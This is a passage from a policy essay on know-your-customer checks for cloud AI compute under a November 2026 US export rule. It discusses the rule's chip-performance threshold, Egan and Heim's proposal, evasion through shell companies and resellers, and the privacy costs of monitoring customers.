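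This test is based on a company's parent, whereas the one in the 2024 cloud proposal was based on its individual beneficial owners. If a Shanghai fund owned 30% of the Singapore company and its local founders owned the rest, the fund would not normally be its parent, so the data centre would probably not need a licence. But the data centre would still have to find out about the stake to reach that conclusion.

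### How many chips reach the threshold

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its H200 chip, but that speed relies on a shortcut that skips zeros. The export measure excludes the shortcut, which halves the speed to 1,979 trillion. Each H200 therefore has a TPP of 15,832, which is consistent with an earlier Bureau of Industry and Security rule that lists the H200 as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP. At that rate, 758 H200s exceed the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second without the shortcut, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so 334 are enough.

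If each chip rented for $3 an hour, 758 H200s would cost about $20 million a year. Only a serious AI developer or a large business would normally rent that many.

It is less clear whether the total covers one customer's use or that of all customers from the listed countries. Morrison Foerster explains that the bureau adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance their work over a network. But the rule's summary refers to "companies" from the listed countries, while its longer explanation refers to "an entity". If all Chinese-owned customers count together, a data centre with 40 of them renting 20 H200s each would need a licence. It would then have to find out who owned even customers renting far less than the threshold.

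The rule applies to chips sent to overseas data centres, so it apparently doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, would have required the provider to identify that customer.

Data centres already supplying Chinese-owned companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. The bureau will decide applications case by case. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

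### The case for checking only large customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) made the first full case for identifying large compute customers, after Microsoft had called for something similar. Egan and Heim argued that the most dangerous AI models would need enormous computing power to train, and that most developers would rent it because building their own data centres was impractical. A government could therefore find those developers through a few cloud companies without burdening everyone who rents a server.

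They proposed a threshold based on the total number of operations a customer uses. They suggested starting at about the number used in GPT-4's training, which by one estimate cost $50 million, and reviewing the threshold regularly. Providers could measure this without looking at customers' data because they already bill by the chip-hour. Above the threshold, a provider would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, check the details against government registers, and ask what the computing power was for. It would also watch for unexpected changes in use and report customers who matched a high-risk profile.

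The November rule instead sets its threshold in TPP, which is a measure of speed, so the threshold depends on how many chips a customer can use at once. A customer who rents 700 H200s for four years gets more total computing power than one who rents 1,500 for a year, but only the second exceeds the threshold. Speed is much easier to check, because the provider knows on the first day how many chips it is supplying. A customer might reach Egan and Heim's total only after months of work. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the total, with the provider cutting off anyone who reached it without passing the checks.

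Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases because they thought almost all customers would use either far less computing power than the threshold or far more. That may have been true in 2023, when only a handful of models had used as much computing power as GPT-4. It is less certain now, because many companies rent large numbers of chips to run models as well as train them, and Egan and Heim's proposal did not cover running models.

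Later papers propose more extensive rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers log all access and use under unique identities, refuse large amounts of computing power to unverified customers, and let regulators inspect the records. It describes this as a natural extension of the success of KYC in finance. Egan and Heim's own account of banking is less encouraging. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers also learned to split payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and shell companies remain a problem.

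The 2023 executive order on AI led only to the 2024 proposal, which never took effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) nevertheless says the order "imposed" identity checks on cloud providers, so it treats the order as a working precedent. Licensing offers a better precedent. Morgan Lewis' *Key US export controls considerations for global data center projects* (2026) reports that the US government has already attached KYC conditions to particular deals involving large numbers of chips. These cases may eventually show how well such checks work, but the government has published little about them.

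A scheme limited to large customers would do almost nothing about the hacking that prompted the 2021 executive order, because hackers who rent ordinary servers would stay far below the threshold of 758 H200s. Egan and Heim therefore suggested light checks for every cloud customer and thorough ones for those above the threshold.

### Two markets

"Cloud" covers two businesses that have little in common apart from the machines. Someone can rent a small server by entering a card number, while a company that wants thousands of connected chips usually has to negotiate a contract. The table compares the two businesses on the points that mattered most for phones and domains. The entries are rough, and providers differ.

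| | Small server, bought by card | Large cluster, bought by contract |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Thousands or more for one provider | Few for each provider |
| Price | Often a few dollars a month | Millions of dollars a year |
| What the provider already knows | An email address, a means of payment and internet addresses | The company, its ability to pay and usually some of its plans |
| Moving abroad | Minutes | Probably weeks or months, if chips are available |
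| Resellers | Many, some of them careless or criminal | Fewer, but one contract can cover many hidden users |
| What a false identity is worth | Little, because the server is easy to replace | Potentially millions, if the customer has no other way to get chips |

The market for small servers closely resembles the markets for domains and prepaid SIMs. Victor, the parcel fraudster, can use the same borrowed identity in all three, and if one host rejects him he can try another that evening. The evidence from domains and SIMs should therefore apply fairly directly to small servers.

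Renting a large cluster is more like taking out a business loan. Egan and Heim point out that contracts worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve a sales team, and that the provider may already investigate the customer to make sure it will be paid. A cloud company has probably met the managers of a $20 million customer, so it would start with more information than phone shops, which knew almost nothing about their customers when they had to begin identifying them.

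*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that providers commonly rent out AI chips by the hour or even by the second. A student can rent eight chips for an afternoon, and the same provider may rent 8,000 to an AI company for a year. Other rentals fall between these two. The closer the amount customers can rent through the ordinary sign-up page comes to the threshold, the less the provider can rely on what its sales staff know about them.

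### Where refused customers could go

When China began requiring documents from buyers of .cn domains, spammers bought .ru domains instead. A developer who needs 1,000 connected chips has fewer alternatives. Egan and Heim argue that chips are so scarce that large customers must request them in advance, and that developers want them in one cluster with fast connections rather than spread across several data centres.

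Supply for Chinese companies was apparently tight even before the rule, whereas spammers never faced such shortages. Downing (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that Nvidia had set its cloud partners a 51% non-Chinese quota and that the black market price of a rack of its B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million.

But scarcity protects mainly against training, which works best on one large cluster. A company that only wants to run a finished model for its users can divide the work. If it rents 700 H200s from each of three unconnected data centres, it gets 2,100 chips without exceeding the threshold at any of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises the same problem for customers refused by a provider, who can spread their work over several providers or countries.

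Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information to catch a company that splits its computing among them, as long as competition law allows it. Cryptographic methods let two providers find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. Matching names would catch a company that used its own name everywhere, but not one that used a different subsidiary with each provider.

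Chinese companies can also rent computing power from domestic providers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* puts about half of the world's data centre capacity in the United States and a substantial share of the rest in China, where Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu run cloud services. These figures cover ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so they exaggerate how easily a refused customer could find an equivalent cluster in China.

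The chips can move too. A week after the rule took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers were offering thousands of B300s. The seller GPU Mart credited the rule with a surge in sales, and a vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians. Sellers have a reason to make the market sound lively, and a week is too short to separate the rule's effect from other causes.

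If that pattern continues, though, this displacement could leave the US government worse off. A provider can see how many chips a renter uses and cut the renter off at any time, as Egan and Heim stress, but nobody can switch off a smuggled chip in a Chinese data centre. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud access partly because it would push Chinese companies towards their own technology or other suppliers. The November rule is milder than a ban, since it allows small volumes and the bureau can grant licences, but the same objection applies if the bureau refuses most licences.

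The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This shows that providers reacted quickly, but not how much computing power Chinese developers lost, because they may have replaced some of it. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may train models at home and run them abroad, which is plausible because running a model is easier to divide among data centres than training one.

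A better measure would be the gap between what Chinese developers pay for comparable chips, at home and abroad, and what everyone else pays. If the rule works, the gap should widen and stay wide. Downing's $2.8 million rack isn't evidence that the rule works because its price rose before the rule took effect, although buyers might have expected the rule.

### Shell companies in place of straw registrants

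Large cloud customers can hide their identity by renting through a shell company, which has genuine registration papers but little or no business of its own, so they don't need someone like Jonas to pass an identity check for them.

There may be few past examples of disguised ownership among cloud customers, because until November 2026 Chinese companies had little reason under export law to hide who owned them when they rented chips abroad. NORC gave a similar explanation for the rarity of stolen identities in WHOIS. Disguised ownership could become much more common now that the owner's nationality matters.

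A shell company with a hired director would also be cheap relative to the contract. At an illustrative $5,000, it would cost 0.025% of a $20 million contract, a far smaller share than Victor paid Jonas. Denmark's identity checks worked partly because fraudsters could abandon a .dk domain and buy another under a different ending. A developer who can't find chips anywhere else will try much harder to pass identity checks.

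However, a shell company would still be unconvincing even with a genuine certificate. A new firm with no staff and no product would have to explain why it needed 1,000 chips and where the money came from. The bureau's guidance lists an order that doesn't match the customer's stated needs as a warning sign. A real business with hidden backers would be a better disguise, but it takes time and money to build.

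Avellar and Grunewald say that exporters' checks are mostly limited to collecting documents and information. They recommend software that searches company filings for links to restricted companies. Such software could find the Shanghai parent in the earlier example if the registers in Singapore and Dubai named the owners. They rate the effectiveness of these checks as medium, since the checks can stop a bad sale but can't show what happens afterwards. They give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared purpose with its line of business.

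Company registers are a weak basis for these searches in some places. Egan and Heim hoped that a new American rule would help by requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury from January 2024. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A cloud provider can still ask an American shell company who owns it, but has no such official record to check the answer against.

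The small number of customers partly makes up for this. Egan and Heim suggested that a government team could investigate some of the companies itself. Mexico could never have done that for more than 100 million phone lines, but an agency could plausibly look closely at several hundred large cloud customers if it had the budget. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Trump administration requested $450 million for the whole bureau for 2027, and they think even that would leave it short of resources.

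Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out AI computing power, is the most prominent suspected case of concealment in this market. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed and says some of the chips may have gone to China. US policymakers are also examining possible links between the company and the Chinese government. These are allegations, and they don't establish who controlled the company. Johnson calls Megaspeed a Chinese company despite its base in Singapore. Under the November rule, a provider would have to decide whether that description was right before renting Megaspeed a large cluster.

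Even inspectors who visit a data centre may be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men took part in a scheme to ship servers illegally to China and set up non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial numbers, for inspectors to find. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The case concerned smuggled hardware rather than rented computing power, but it shows how much effort people will make to get valuable chips.

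The bureau evidently does not rely on ownership checks alone. The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. The licence requirement is much less targeted than an ownership check, since it also burdens honest local companies, but a shell company in Singapore can't avoid it just by hiding its Chinese owner.

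### Resellers and the temptation to accept

Resellers can hide the end users of AI chips, just as they can with ordinary servers. A firm could rent 5,000 chips, divide them among 50 customers and tell the data centre nothing about who those customers are. The November rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so the data centre has to look beyond the firm that signed the contract. Egan and Heim likewise wanted providers to investigate, where relevant, the firms that rent from their customers.

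A data centre should find it easier to oversee resellers through a few large contracts than through thousands of small ones. It can refuse to sign unless the reseller agrees to disclose its own large customers, and it can send someone to inspect the reseller's records. Avellar and Grunewald also propose independent audits of how much computing power cloud providers supply to each customer. They rate these audits as moderately effective and call them a new idea for export controls, so the audits have no track record yet.

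Sellers of computing power may have worse incentives than sellers of SIMs. A shopkeeper who ignored a doubtful identity card earned a small commission, while a data centre that accepts a doubtful explanation of ownership can earn millions and may already have borrowed money to buy the chips. The ban on deliberate ignorance is meant to counter this, but officials have to prove that the company ignored something. The Bank of Boston case suggests that providers will probably take the duty more seriously after a large penalty.

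### What a check costs

The cost of identity checks, which threatened small hosts under the 2024 proposal, hardly matters for large contracts. A provider could spend $50,000 on lawyers to trace the owners of a customer paying $20 million a year. That is only 0.25% of the first year's payments, so the provider has little reason to turn away foreign customers to save on checks.

Costs could still grow. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies in the United States spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Banks have far more customers than AI data centres, so this is not a forecast, but it shows how expensive checking can become when it covers a whole market and continues after the account opens. Providers would need to repeat checks on cluster customers too, because a customer can change owners during a contract.

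The threshold also protects small customers only if providers can ignore them. If all Chinese-owned customers count towards one total, a data centre may have to ask every customer about ownership, including the student with eight chips. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves customers from the listed countries. That might keep the sites from being counted together, but the operator would still have to know which customers were from those countries.

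Some honest companies would lose access even if the checks were affordable. Suppose two Chinese engineers move to Singapore and start a medical software company with money from a Shanghai investor who owns 20%. These facts would not necessarily trigger the licence rule, but a cautious provider may refuse the company to avoid a dispute with the US government. Unlike refugees without papers, the founders could be refused even though they can prove who they are. Egan and Heim's possible signs of high risk include directors who are currently affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern, and many scientists who pose no danger would fit that description.

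### From who the customer is to what it does

Collecting a company's name and registration number is much less intrusive than collecting the home address of everyone who buys a SIM. Large customers also have lawyers who can negotiate how providers use their data. But a company's beneficial owners would still lose some privacy, because the information Egan and Heim list for them includes dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. Fewer people would have to supply these details than for a SIM register, but a leaked list of the owners of major AI companies would be useful to kidnappers and foreign spies.

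The amount of computing power a developer rents can also be a commercial secret, because it can reveal when the developer is preparing a new model. Cloud providers already know these amounts from billing, and some large providers develop competing models. Reporting the amounts to a government or sharing them with other providers would give more people access to them.

Privacy becomes a much larger problem when providers have to find out what customers do with the chips. The November rule puts some pressure on providers to do this because it exempts recommender systems. A Chinese online shop that rents 2,000 H200s to recommend shoes needs no licence, but it might use the same chips to train a language model. Checking the shop's name and owners wouldn't show the provider how it uses them.

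Some AI platforms keep records that would help. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google keeps its logs for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. But these records come from services where the company runs the model and receives each request. A customer that rents chips and runs its own software does not send requests through the provider's model. Some providers also offer "confidential computing", which uses special hardware to hide data even from the machine's owner.

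Egan and Heim think providers can learn enough without inspecting the customer's software, from the number of chips, how the customer wants them connected and how many hours they run. Training and running a model tend to differ in these respects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more cautious. It warns that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when a customer spreads the work over several providers, and that power use alone isn't enough to distinguish training from a climate simulation. Distinguishing a shop's recommendation system from a language model would probably be harder still, because both are AI systems that can use the same chips.

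Reading the customer's data would give a clearer answer, but it would also expose patients' records, unpublished research and models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that automated systems could inspect only activity that closely matched particular kinds of misuse, though for customers who run their own software on rented hardware this might need advances in confidential computing. Until those exist, a provider checking the online shop's story has to trust the shop's description, rely on rough signs such as power use, or ask for access that many honest customers would refuse.
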